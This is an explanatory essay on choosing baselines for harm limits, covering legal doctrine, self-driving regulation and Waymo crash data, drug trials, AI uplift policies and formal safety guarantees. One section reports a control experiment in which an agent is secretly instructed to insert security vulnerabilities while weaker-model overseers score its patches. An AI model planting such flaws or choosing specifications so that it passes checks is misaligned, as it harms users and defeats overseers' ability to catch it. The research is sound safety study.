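Loss of chance is easier to transfer because it replaces a claim about one patient with a difference between two probabilities. A specification that allows the carer to reduce a patient's chance of survival by at most 5 percentage points would forbid the delay in *Herskovits*. The limit has to apply separately to each group of patients that doctors can tell apart, or the carer could offset a loss in one group with a gain in another.

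Every action eventually changes the weather, so a specification could use foreseeability to limit which effects count, ignoring those that no reasonable forecast links to the action. In a formal proof, however, whoever builds the world model decides what counts as foreseeable. If the model omits the fact that oil can burn on water, the verifier will approve a spill. Courts ask what a reasonable person should have foreseen, partly so that defendants cannot escape liability by ignoring risks. If an AI system predicts better than any person, this standard would excuse harms that the system foresaw but a person would not have, so the specification would have to count those harms too.

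Courts also rule after the events have happened. The House of Lords had already decided *Baker* when it heard *Jobling*, and it could treat a disease differently from a robbery because it knew which had occurred. Engineers must specify such distinctions before the system runs, and a capable system may look for cases they left out.

A court would know whose camp the drone had hit, but the engineers have to set a limit on the risk of harm without knowing. Suppose the drone puts the chance that its target is the rebel camp at 70 per cent. If it holds its fire, the refugees will certainly die, and if it attacks, they have a 70 per cent chance of living. With holding fire as the baseline, the expected harm to the refugees from attacking is zero. Under the definition by Beckers and colleagues, attacking has a 30 per cent chance of harming them, so a 5 per cent limit on that chance would forbid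 the attack and leave them to the rebels.

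## What baselines do regulators and AI developers use?

Regulators, like engineers, have to set limits before anyone gets hurt. For self-driving cars, most regulators use a human driver as the baseline, but they don't all define that driver the same way.

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by the transport minister, proposed that the state license automated driving only if it was expected to cause less harm than human driving. The commission called this a positive balance of risks. According to a summary by iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, the commission considered automated driving an ethical imperative if it met that condition. The rule compares total harm and doesn't specify what kind of human driver is the baseline. An industry paper on BMW Group's website takes the baseline to be average human driving.

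UN Regulation 157, which dates from 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. Some of its requirements are numerical. For example, a car travelling at 60 km/h must stay at least 26.7 metres behind the one in front, according to the text on Lexploria, a legal research site. For conditions without a specific rule, the baseline is "a competent and careful human driver", and the system must do at least as well as that driver could.

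An annex turns this driver into a simple model. When another car cuts in, the modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognize the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. At 60 km/h, the car travels about 19 metres before braking starts. The automated system must avoid any collision that the modelled driver would have avoided. This baseline is easy to compute, but the modelled driver only reacts to danger, while careful people also slow down in anticipation of it. The annex also contains a second model, and in simulations of 38 real near-crashes, one of the two generally braked later than the people involved had.

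### Two British aims and a global rule

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles with two aims, set out in the section headed *Statement of safety principles* (2024). Automated vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and their use should make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. The baseline is a type of human driver for the first aim and the counterfactual safety of British roads without automated vehicles for the second.

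A fleet can achieve either aim without the other. Suppose careful drivers have one crash per million miles and average drivers have two. A fleet with 1.5 would make the roads safer if it replaced average drivers, even though it would crash more often than careful drivers do. A fleet with one would match careful drivers, but it would cause more crashes overall if its passengers would otherwise have taken the train.

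The principles are still a draft. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a UK government consultation that opened in June, proposes holding automated vehicles to the standard of careful and competent drivers, though the Act would allow a higher one. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought this standard too low. Others said it is already above the average, because average drivers include some who are drunk or distracted. Britain's Law Commissions had previously suggested three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and anything safer than the average driver. Everyone they consulted agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but opinions differed beyond that. The government plans to put the final principles before Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers'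 Association (BIBA, 2026).

The draft lists behaviours that examiners can test in advance, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic laws. It sets no numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions. Nobody can know a vehicle's collision rate before it goes on the road, and the government expects British fleets to be too small for some time to produce statistically significant results. The Dutch vehicle authority describes a more specific driver, one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

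In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted global rules for fully automated driving. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* (2026) reports that the United States, China, the European Union, Japan and Britain backed them. One version, draft Regulation 185, will let countries accept each other's approvals, but it is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on July 30. It counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object.

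According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), the draft's central principle is that a system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Under proposed guidance, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, this driver is a general concept, and manufacturers should explain how they apply it. They may use a reference driver, a set of behaviours or a combination, with no approach presumed better. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same standard using different baselines, although authorities would be able to see which baseline each had chosen.

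### One crash and three drivers

Suppose sober, attentive drivers have one crash per million miles, and drunk or distracted drivers have ten. If the second group drives 5 per cent of all miles, the average is 1.45. A car with 1.2 crashes per million miles crashes 17 per cent less often than the average driver but 20 per cent more often than a sober, attentive one. Compared with an ideal driver who never crashes, every one of its crashes is a failure.

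The choice of baseline driver can also change the verdict on a single crash. On January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. The child, who had run into the road from behind a parked SUV, suffered minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. With that driver as the baseline, the car made the accident less serious.

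The modelled driver apparently approaches at the taxi's own speed, so the comparison begins only when the child appears. NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation and noted that it was drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026) reports self-driving safety researcher Phil Koopman's view that the right baseline is a careful and competent driver who adjusts to the context. Such a driver would have slowed before any child ran out.

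A rough calculation shows how much the approach speed matters. Braking equally hard over the same distance takes a fixed amount off the square of the speed. The taxi braked from 17 mph to 6 mph, so the same braking would have stopped it from a little under 16 mph. The attentive human's later braking would have stopped the car from 9 mph. A driver who reacted more slowly but approached more cautiously might therefore never have touched the child. The verdict depends on when the comparison begins, as it does with the AI carer's addictive drug.

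Changing Lanes is sympathetic to the stricter baseline but identifies problems with it. Engineers have to know in advance how much caution is enough. If regulators decide this only after a crash, they can always conclude that the car should have been going more slowly. A higher standard may also delay the introduction of automated cars, while drunk or exhausted people keep driving. But the argument from delay would justify allowing any car that beats the average, however it behaves around children. Changing Lanes suggests writing explicit rules for obviously dangerous places, such as school zones, and accepting that a crash elsewhere does not automatically mean the car was at fault.

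### 271 million miles

The largest published comparison uses the average human driver as its baseline. Waymo compares its driverless cars' crashes, regardless of fault, with those of all human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas. Over 271.3 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026, it reports 82 per cent fewer crashes that caused an injury, 82 per cent fewer that set off an airbag, and 95 per cent fewer that caused a serious injury or death. Its cars had about 3 crashes that caused a serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. Injury crashes were 93 per cent rarer for pedestrians, 86 per cent rarer for cyclists and 82 per cent rarer for motorcyclists.

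The human rate comes from police records and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Human drivers crash more often in some parts of a city than in others, so Waymo weights each area in proportion to the miles its own cars drive there.

Waymo also adjusts the human crash rate for crashes not reported to the police. A US government estimate puts these at 32 per cent of injury crashes, while Waymo has to report every crash in which someone claims to be hurt. The company therefore raises the human rate for injury crashes from about 2.6 to 3.77 per million miles, which increases its estimated reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers from 74 to 82 per cent. It doesn't adjust the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

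The table shows injury crashes per million miles in each city.

| City | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |

The injury crash rate of human drivers differs between cities much more than Waymo's does. Waymo's reduction relative to human drivers is largest in San Francisco, although its cars have more injury crashes per mile there than in Phoenix. If Waymo compared its Los Angeles cars with San Francisco's drivers, the reduction in Los Angeles would be 87 per cent instead of 65.

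Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages. It also can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. Insurance data allow a comparison with a somewhat better group, the drivers of the newest vehicles, which have more safety features. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million Waymo miles, claims for property damage were 88 per cent lower than for all drivers and 86 per cent lower than for the newest vehicles. Claims for bodily injury were 92 and 90 per cent lower, respectively.

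These percentages imply that the newest vehicles themselves had about 14 per cent fewer property claims and 20 per cent fewer injury claims than the average. The stricter baseline makes little difference to Waymo, but a company only 10 per cent better than the average would not meet it.

*Rise of the machines*, an independent study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), dealt with unreported crashes in the opposite way. The researchers left the human crash rate unadjusted and removed minor incidents from the driverless cars' record. They read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. By this measure, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers between 2021 and 2024. They rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often, but were rear-ended only 40 per cent less often. The researchers acknowledge that their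 judgements were subjective and that nobody could keep reading every report as fleets grow.

Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, and Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that other companies do not, so researchers can't calculate meaningful crash rates for them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that files federal crash reports, but it can compare only the mix of crash types.

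Some critics think current human driving is too low a standard, however accurately researchers measure it. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" better than nothing but "an unlivable standard". The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) warned EU regulators that if they judged an automated parking service by national accident figures from decades ago, they might approve something more dangerous than what people use today. ETSC wants them to use recent figures for the same kind of place and service, and to set the target above current performance.

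### Fewer injuries, but to different people

At the rate for human drivers, Waymo's mileage would have produced about 1,020 injury crashes, but its cars had about 180. These totals don't show whether all, some or none of the people hurt in those 180 crashes would also have been hurt with human drivers, just as survival rates couldn't show which patients a treatment had killed.

In 2023 a vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car operated by Cruise, another driverless taxi company. The Cruise car then dragged her along the road, which Teoh and colleagues say probably injured her further. A human driver who realized that someone was under the car would presumably have stopped.

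A positive balance of risks allows such injuries as long as the total falls. The German commission did oppose offsetting one victim against another in unavoidable accidents, but it accepted that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries in general could be justifiable.

The British draft gives some protection to groups, since one of its principles is to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Suppose automated cars reduce injuries to people in cars from 90 to 45 a year but raise injuries to cyclists from 10 to 15. Total injuries fall from 100 to 60, but the principle would probably rule this out because injuries to cyclists rise by half.

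The principle doesn't protect an individual cyclist when cyclists as a group have become safer. An automated car might hit her where a human driver would not have. Even if she, too, faced a lower risk when she set out that morning, that doesn't show that the car did her no harm.

### Railways and new drugs

The French railway principle GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good") requires the overall risk of a new rail system to be no greater than that of an equivalent existing one. The European railway standard EN 50126 describes it as one way to decide what risk is acceptable. Because the principle compares only overall risk, a new metro could meet it even if its doors injured more people, as long as a reduction in falls onto the track made up for those injuries.

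Under this rule, an operator might try to justify a new line by comparing it with an obsolete one. EU regulations on railway risk assessment prevent this by requiring that a reference system would still qualify for approval today. Because each generation has to be at least as safe overall as the one before, the standard should not decline over time.

Medical researchers sometimes accept a new drug that works slightly less well than the standard one, because it may be cheaper or easier to take. In a non-inferiority trial, they decide in advance on a margin, the largest loss of effectiveness they would allow. If the standard drug cures 80 per cent of patients and the margin is 5 percentage points, the new drug passes when the results make a cure rate below 75 per cent very unlikely.

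Suppose a drug that cures 76 per cent of patients passes such a trial and becomes the new standard. Its successor could cure 72 per cent. After five rounds, the standard drug would cure 60 per cent, although no trial allowed a loss of more than 5 points. If half of all patients recover without treatment, the drug's benefit would have shrunk from 30 points to 10. Statisticians call this biocreep. Such a regular decline is unlikely, because a drug close to the margin will often fail its trial, but the margin alone doesn't prevent it.

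The US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance on these trials bases the margin on how much better the standard drug is than a placebo. Researchers often require the new drug to keep at least half of that advantage. A single approval under this rule can't eliminate the advantage, but if each new drug is compared with the last one approved, an advantage of 30 points could shrink to 15 and then to 7.5. Comparing each new drug with the best proven treatment instead would stop the decline.

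The ordinary standard of care can decline without any trials. Since *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), English courts have generally not found a doctor negligent if a responsible body of doctors would accept what the doctor did. If the whole profession became less careful, this baseline would fall too. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords limited the problem by holding that a court can reject an accepted practice that has no logical basis. A specification that compares an AI carer with ordinary nursing would need a similar check, especially if nurses came to rely on the carer and lost some of their skills.

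### More dangerous than a search engine?

Developers of the most capable AI models also use baselines, often to measure "uplift", which is how much more harm a person could do with a model than without it. A model that only repeats what a novice could find with a search engine or in a textbook has zero uplift, even if its answers sound alarming.

Hong and colleagues measured uplift in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with the internet only. The participants attempted five tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus from its genetic material. The main outcome was how many participants completed a core set of these tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) did so, compared with five in the control group (6.6 per cent).

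The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore doesn't rule out a substantial uplift, and developers have since released much stronger models. The result also depends on the control group, because the same AI users might have looked far more capable compared with people who had only a textbook.

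That control group is becoming harder to recreate because search engines now show AI-written answers above their ordinary results. A future trial that let its control group use these answers would in effect compare a new AI model with an older one. The measured uplift would probably be smaller, even though people with the new model could do just as much damage.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, partly guards against this. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information from a model if the same information is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a broadly capable AI model. A developer therefore can't claim the exclusion because a rival's chatbot gives the same information. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies when someone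 has copied a chatbot's answer onto an ordinary website. The exclusion also may not apply to a model that diagnoses why a novice's experiment failed, because it covers only information that is available elsewhere in a similar form.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) uses a baseline with a fixed date. One way a model can reach the "High" level in biology is by giving novices meaningful help towards creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. That was the year before ChatGPT appeared, so newer AI models can't raise the baseline. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and conclude that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

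Anthropic included a similar clause in the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's model would then add little to the risk. The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry.

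A good argument for such clauses is that if anyone can already download an equally dangerous model, holding back another one protects few people and denies its benefits to many. But as with the two railway fires, once two dangerous models are available, each developer can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would make little difference.

The baseline can also rise without any single reckless release. Suppose each new model raises a novice's chance of success by a tenth compared with the best model already available. Twelve such releases would more than triple the chance, though none would look alarming on its own. Comparing each model with the tools of 2021 would show the whole increase, but not whether withholding the latest model would still prevent anything. A developer could publish both the total increase and the increase from the latest model. The first helps governments decide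 how much protection people need, while the second is more relevant to whether the developer should release the model.

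## Does a formal guarantee inherit the baseline problem?

Regulators mostly use baselines as limits, so they don't approve a car that drives worse than the reference driver. Researchers who study side effects have mostly used baselines to set penalties. An agent with an impact penalty loses reward for moving away from the baseline, but it will still do so if the reward for moving is large enough. A formal guarantee works like the regulator's limit. If a verifier proves that an AI carer never leaves a patient more than 10 points worse off than ordinary nursing would, no reward will make the carer cross that limit, as long as the world model is right.

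A penalty also rewards every reduction in deviation until none is left, whereas a carer whose shortfall is limited to 10 points gains nothing by cutting it from 8 to 3. A limit therefore removes the incentives that distort behaviour under a penalty, as long as the system is comfortably within it. If the system would otherwise exceed the limit, it must do what the penalty only encouraged, and if it can't, no policy satisfies the limit.

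### Interference, offsetting and unsafe inaction

Suppose the specification in the sushi restaurant example requires the world to stay close to its starting state, and eaten sushi counts as too large a change. The agent must then stop the person from eating, even if its task has nothing to do with sushi. If it cannot, the verifier rejects every agent, including one that does nothing. Comparing the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing from the start solves this problem for a limit, as it did for a penalty.

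The limit can require offsetting only if it counts improvements as deviations. If it does, an agent that takes the vase off the conveyor belt may break a tight limit by completing its task. It then has to put the vase back if the limit applies only at the end, or must leave the vase on the belt if the limit applies throughout. A limit that counts only losses still permits offsetting, so a carer could let a patient lose everything it had added to her welfare. Whether the carer would do this depends on the rest of its objective, such as whether it also has orders to save money.

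A strict limit can also rule out good plans. With stepwise inaction and simulated futures, the agent that has to go to the store incurs a single penalty for opening the front door but can still go. If the specification allows no damage at all, the agent can never open the door, even if it would close the door a second later.

Unsafe inaction undermines a guarantee most. In the highway example from Lindner and colleagues, doing nothing leads to a crash, so a verifier could easily prove that even a badly driven car never does worse than inaction. If the guarantee also limited improvements over inaction, the car would have to end its journey in roughly the state a crash would have left it in. An agent that was only penalized for such improvements could still drive safely if the reward outweighed the penalty.

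### A backup that can still take over

The agent can't open the door because the simulation assumes that it will do nothing afterwards. The simplex architecture, a design from control engineering, uses a competent backup instead of inaction. It pairs an advanced controller, which may be a neural network that nobody can analyse, with a simpler backup. Before each step, a monitor checks whether the backup could still bring the system to safety after that step. If not, the backup takes over immediately. With a backup that can close the door, the agent would be allowed to open it and go to the store.

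The water tank shows how the proof works. The tank overflows at 100 units, 20 flow in per step, and an open valve lets out 30. Suppose the valve now takes one step to open. Every level below 80 is recoverable, because if the backup takes over there, the water rises by 20 while the valve opens, stays below 100, and then falls by 10 per step. An advanced controller that aims for a full tank may keep the valve shut at 55, because the next level, 75, is recoverable. Keeping it shut at 75 would lead to 95, from which the backup could not prevent a spill, so the monitor hands control to the backup at 75. The water then peaks at 95 and falls. The proof concerns only the backup and the monitor, so it holds whatever the advanced controller proposes.

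In a version called black-box simplex, the monitor needs to predict the advanced controller's behaviour only a couple of steps ahead. This makes verification easier, since errors in a world model accumulate over time. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest something similar for whole deployments. An AI system would run for a fixed period, then shut down or switch to a safe mode unless the verifier had approved it for another period.

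A poor fallback has opposite effects in the two kinds of guarantee. When a guarantee compares an action with inaction, a worse result from inaction makes the test easier to pass. In the simplex architecture, a worse backup can save the system from fewer states, so the advanced controller has less freedom. This gives the operator a reason to build a good backup. It also means an AI carer can't gain freedom by making its patient dependent on it. If the backup is the ward's nurses, and they must always be able to keep the patient at 70 or above, the monitor will reject the first dose of the addictive drug, provided its model of nursing includes the withdrawal symptoms.

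The guarantee assumes that the backup works as the model predicts and that the system starts in a recoverable state. What counts as recoverable depends on how someone defines safety. An absolute condition such as the overflow mark is the natural choice, but it reintroduces the problem of the patient whose illness will take her to 40 whatever anyone does. The nurses could not keep her at 70 from any state, so the monitor has no recoverable state to preserve. For a patient who could reach 90, the architecture requires only 70.

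### No worse than the existing policy

Safe policy improvement is a family of methods for replacing a policy already in use, such as a hospital's current treatment rules, on the strength of records of how it has performed. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π, and π₀ for the existing policy. The method should adopt a new policy only when it can ensure that

P( J(π) ≥ J(π₀) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ,

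where ζ is the loss that the hospital will tolerate and δ is the chance of error. If the records are too thin to support any change, the hospital keeps its existing policy.

Suppose a hospital's patients average 80 on a scale from 0 to 100 under the current rules. A new policy would treat some of them differently, and the records contain 1,000 patients who happened to get the treatment it recommends and who averaged 85. Hoeffding's inequality gives 95 per cent confidence that the true average is no more than 3.9 points lower, which is still above 80, so the new policy passes with ζ set to zero. With only 100 such patients, the margin would be 12 points and the hospital would keep its current rules. In practice, doctors don't assign treatments at random. The method has to correct for this, and it can do so only if the records include whatever guided the doctors' choices. The correction usually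 widens the margin. The method also assumes that future patients will resemble past ones.

This baseline is ordinary practice and is unusually well documented. It avoids the problem of unsafe inaction as long as current practice is reasonably good. But if the current treatment injures people, the guarantee allows a new policy to injure as many. A tolerance above zero also allows each replacement to be slightly worse than the last, as in a series of non-inferiority trials. The guarantee applies to an average, so a hospital that gave no treatment could switch to treatment 2 even though it kills some patients who would have lived untreated.

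### Braking as the default

*Do No Harm* (Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker, 2024) tried to limit harm case by case, using the definition by Richens and colleagues as a constraint for training simulated vehicles. A rule against all collisions can't always be satisfied, because a vehicle sometimes starts in or slides into a position where it can no longer avoid one. Training programs often enforce a rule by raising the weight of a penalty until the agent complies. If compliance is impossible, the weight keeps rising and learning becomes unstable.

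Vaskov and colleagues require the vehicle to do no worse than a default policy would have done from the same position. The vehicle can always meet this requirement by following the default. This avoids the problem with the absolute floor on the hospital ward, where no carer could satisfy the specification for some patients.

They gave two reasons for comparing outcomes in each case rather than on average. The weakest version of the rule averages over all starting positions, so good results from easy positions can hide bad ones from hard positions. A second version compares averages at each starting position, but still averages over random events. Suppose the road is equally likely to be dry or icy. On the dry road, the vehicle avoids a collision of severity 4 that the default would have had, and on the icy road it has a collision of severity 4 that the default would have avoided. The averages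 are equal, so the vehicle passes. Under the harm constraint, the expected harm is 2, because the gain on the dry road doesn't offset the harm on the icy road.

One test used a rover on a U-shaped track with uncertain grip, and the other used a tractor-trailer that had to park. Both defaults braked as hard as possible. The rover's default also steered towards the middle of the track, while the truck's held the wheels at their current angle. Half of the rovers and 22 per cent of the trucks started where the default could not prevent a violation. The table shows how often the trained vehicles did harm under the best version of each kind of constraint.

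| Constraint | Rover | Tractor-trailer |
|---|---|---|
| No comparison with the default | 5% | 16% |
| Comparison averaged over all starts | 4% | 19% |
| Comparison of averages at each position | 3% | 14% |
| Harm in each case | 2% | 11% |

The constraint required zero harm, so even the best vehicles violated it. Vaskov and colleagues used it to guide training and did not prove that the result satisfied it. Their method also needs a simulator that can replay the same random events under the default, which a hospital doesn't have. In the simulator, the method added only 5 per cent to the training time for the rover and 25 per cent for the truck.

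The researchers designed the defaults by hand, and hard braking is not the best a truck can do. Some of the trained trucks avoided collisions that braking alone would not have prevented. If the default could also steer around obstacles, the baseline would have been stricter, and some behaviour that counted as harmless in these tests would have counted as harm.

### A budget for violations

The method by Overman and Bayati, which penalizes a language-model agent for departing from a cautious baseline action, does come with a proof. It limits how often bad outcomes happen over the long run. After each action, the program observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and changes the penalty's weight β to

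β + η(ℓ − α),

where α is the target rate of loss and η sets the size of the adjustments. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a bad outcome raises the weight by 0.285 and a good one lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 good outcomes to cancel one bad one.

The proof rests on the baseline action. Above some weight β̄, the agent always takes it. Overman and Bayati assume that this action never causes a loss, which means that the weight can't climb much beyond β̄. Since losses above the target rate are what push the weight up, there can only be so many of them. If the weight starts at β₀, the average loss over T actions is at most

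α + ((β̄ − β₀)/η + 1)/T.

The last term shrinks towards zero as T grows. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, provided the overseers score every other action at least slightly differently from the baseline.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software issues. For each issue, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. Half of the time, on average, they secretly instructed the agent to insert a security vulnerability into the most thorough patch. The agent always wrote the minimal patch honestly, and this patch served as the baseline. Ten overseers based on a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch after seeing it alongside four random files from the project.

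| Setting | Vulnerable patches chosen | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The program stayed close to its targets, which is impressive given how little the overseers knew. But the 5 per cent setting solved only 7 more issues than the minimal patches, and it let through 15 vulnerable patches. A company can use the guarantee to predict how many violations to expect, but it still has to decide whether solving the extra issues is worth them.

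In a second test, the agent played text adventures in which many choices involve lying, stealing or violence. The games have no "do nothing" action, so the baseline was the available action with the fewest ethical violations, and only violations beyond that number counted as losses. The baseline action therefore causes no loss by definition, even if it is a theft. In one game, with a target of 15 per cent, the program reduced the violation rate from 21.5 to 12.7 per cent, and the agent scored about as well as without oversight. With a target of 5 per cent, the rate was slightly too high, at 6.2 per cent, probably because 100 steps were too few for the last term of the bound to become negligible.

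The program has to observe each loss, at least roughly and after a limited delay. It can do this for a vulnerability the researchers planted, but not when the loss depends on whether a patient who died might have lived without treatment. Overman and Bayati also say the method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes. A limit on the long-run rate of violations offers little protection when even one is unacceptable.

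### Has the problem only moved?

Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone can write specifications that cover the dangers people worry about most. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds argued that a design with a world model, a specification and a verifier has not solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", because someone must still show that the model matches the world. He would prefer developers to work directly on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen.

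Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) makes a similar case with examples. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but their proof covered only bugs in the code, not the landing itself. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk of failure on such missions. Dickson also argues that a proof about harmful DNA would require a full specification of harm, and that misinformation is even harder to define because a genuine photograph shown out of context can mislead people.

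Supporters reply that they need much less than this for a narrow task. A commenter on Dickson's article objects that the actual proposal was a synthesizer that can't make certain pathogens, which doesn't require anyone to simulate a human body. To guard against unknown viruses, supporters have also suggested refusing any sequence whose proteins could help a virus enter a human cell. A verifier could check this with a model of a tiny patch of cell membrane. The rule needs no baseline, but it would also block some useful gene therapies. Supporters themselves consider the approach unpromising for chatbots, whose effects depend on how individual people react. The two sides seem to disagree more about how much of the danger these specifications cover than about which ones people can write.

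Dalrymple and colleagues also defend explicit specifications because outsiders can inspect them. In other dangerous industries, developers have to state the assumptions behind a safety assessment, and regulators can reject them. Explicit baselines have the same advantage. If a carer's specification sets the default utility at 60, a patients' group can read it and argue for 80. People who rate a chatbot's answers as harmful or harmless must also be using a baseline, but usually nobody writes it down.

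Their third reply is that most other approaches to AI safety also have to formalize what a system should do. This fairly answers anyone who thinks only formal proofs have this difficulty, but it doesn't make the difficulty smaller, and Hatfield-Dodds's description fits the baseline well. Proving a limit moves the choice of baseline from the penalty to the specification, where more people can see it.

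Some guarantees leave that choice to whoever defines harm. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues derived a bound on the probability of harm when the true theory of the world is unknown. Each theory gives a probability that a proposed action will cause a harmful event, which must be defined in advance. The system updates the probability of each theory as evidence arrives. If the true theory starts with probability *p*, there is a chance of at least 1 − δ that its probability never falls below δ*p*. A cautious verifier can therefore use the highest risk predicted by any theory above that threshold. With *p* = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the threshold is 0.5 per cent, so a theory with a probability of 1 per cent would be enough to block a dose if it predicted a 30 per cent chance of killing the patient.

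More evidence normally tightens this bound by pushing false theories below the threshold. This doesn't work when harm is defined as ending up worse off than without treatment. The three populations with identical survival rates correspond to three theories that predict the same survival records, so no number of records can distinguish them. If the theory in which the treatment harms 20 per cent of patients starts out plausible enough, it stays above the threshold and the bound stays at 20 per cent.

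The main public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple developed his plan. The programme's work includes a modelling language that can represent several kinds of uncertainty. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams with expertise in category theory, formal verification and the integration of AI into society, and marks the programme's funding as open.

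### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Dickson expected AI to help more with proving theorems than with modelling the world or writing specifications. Proving has since become much easier. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Mathematicians had expected this to take years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the agents took 11 days and wrote 13 million lines in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. The finished proof uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

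Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* (2026) reports that people occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics and no Lean except one line, the statement of the theorem. That line is the specification. If it had been wrong, the agents could have produced 13 million correct lines proving a different statement. A program therefore compared the line with the statement of the theorem in Mathlib, the main public library of Lean mathematics, and found that they matched.

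There is no such library entry for harm. Mathematicians have agreed for centuries on what Fermat's equation means, but the definitions by Richens and colleagues and by Beckers and colleagues give different answers about the same two treatments. The agents wrote thousands of other statements themselves, and some were false. Other agents usually checked each statement before anyone worked on it, which caught several errors early. Attempts to prove a false statement would also have failed, and a statement that was too weak would have been useless in the next step. A definition of harm, like Fermat's equation, is part of the final statement to be proved, so no later step would fail if the baseline were badly chosen.

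Proofs that take little work to produce could still help people choose a baseline. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI systems to find cases where two candidate specifications disagree. For a hospital, such a system might find the patient who ends at 50, above the result of inaction but below that of ordinary nursing. Doctors and patients could then debate whether that outcome counts as harm before the carer treats anyone. The hospital could also ask for a proof against each baseline, where previously only one would have been practical.

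A manufacturer can use the same tools to try one baseline after another until its carer passes. It could then publish only the successful proof. Checking that proof would not reveal the failures, because the proof itself would be correct. A regulator could prevent this selective reporting by naming the baselines in advance and requiring the manufacturer to publish the result for each one.
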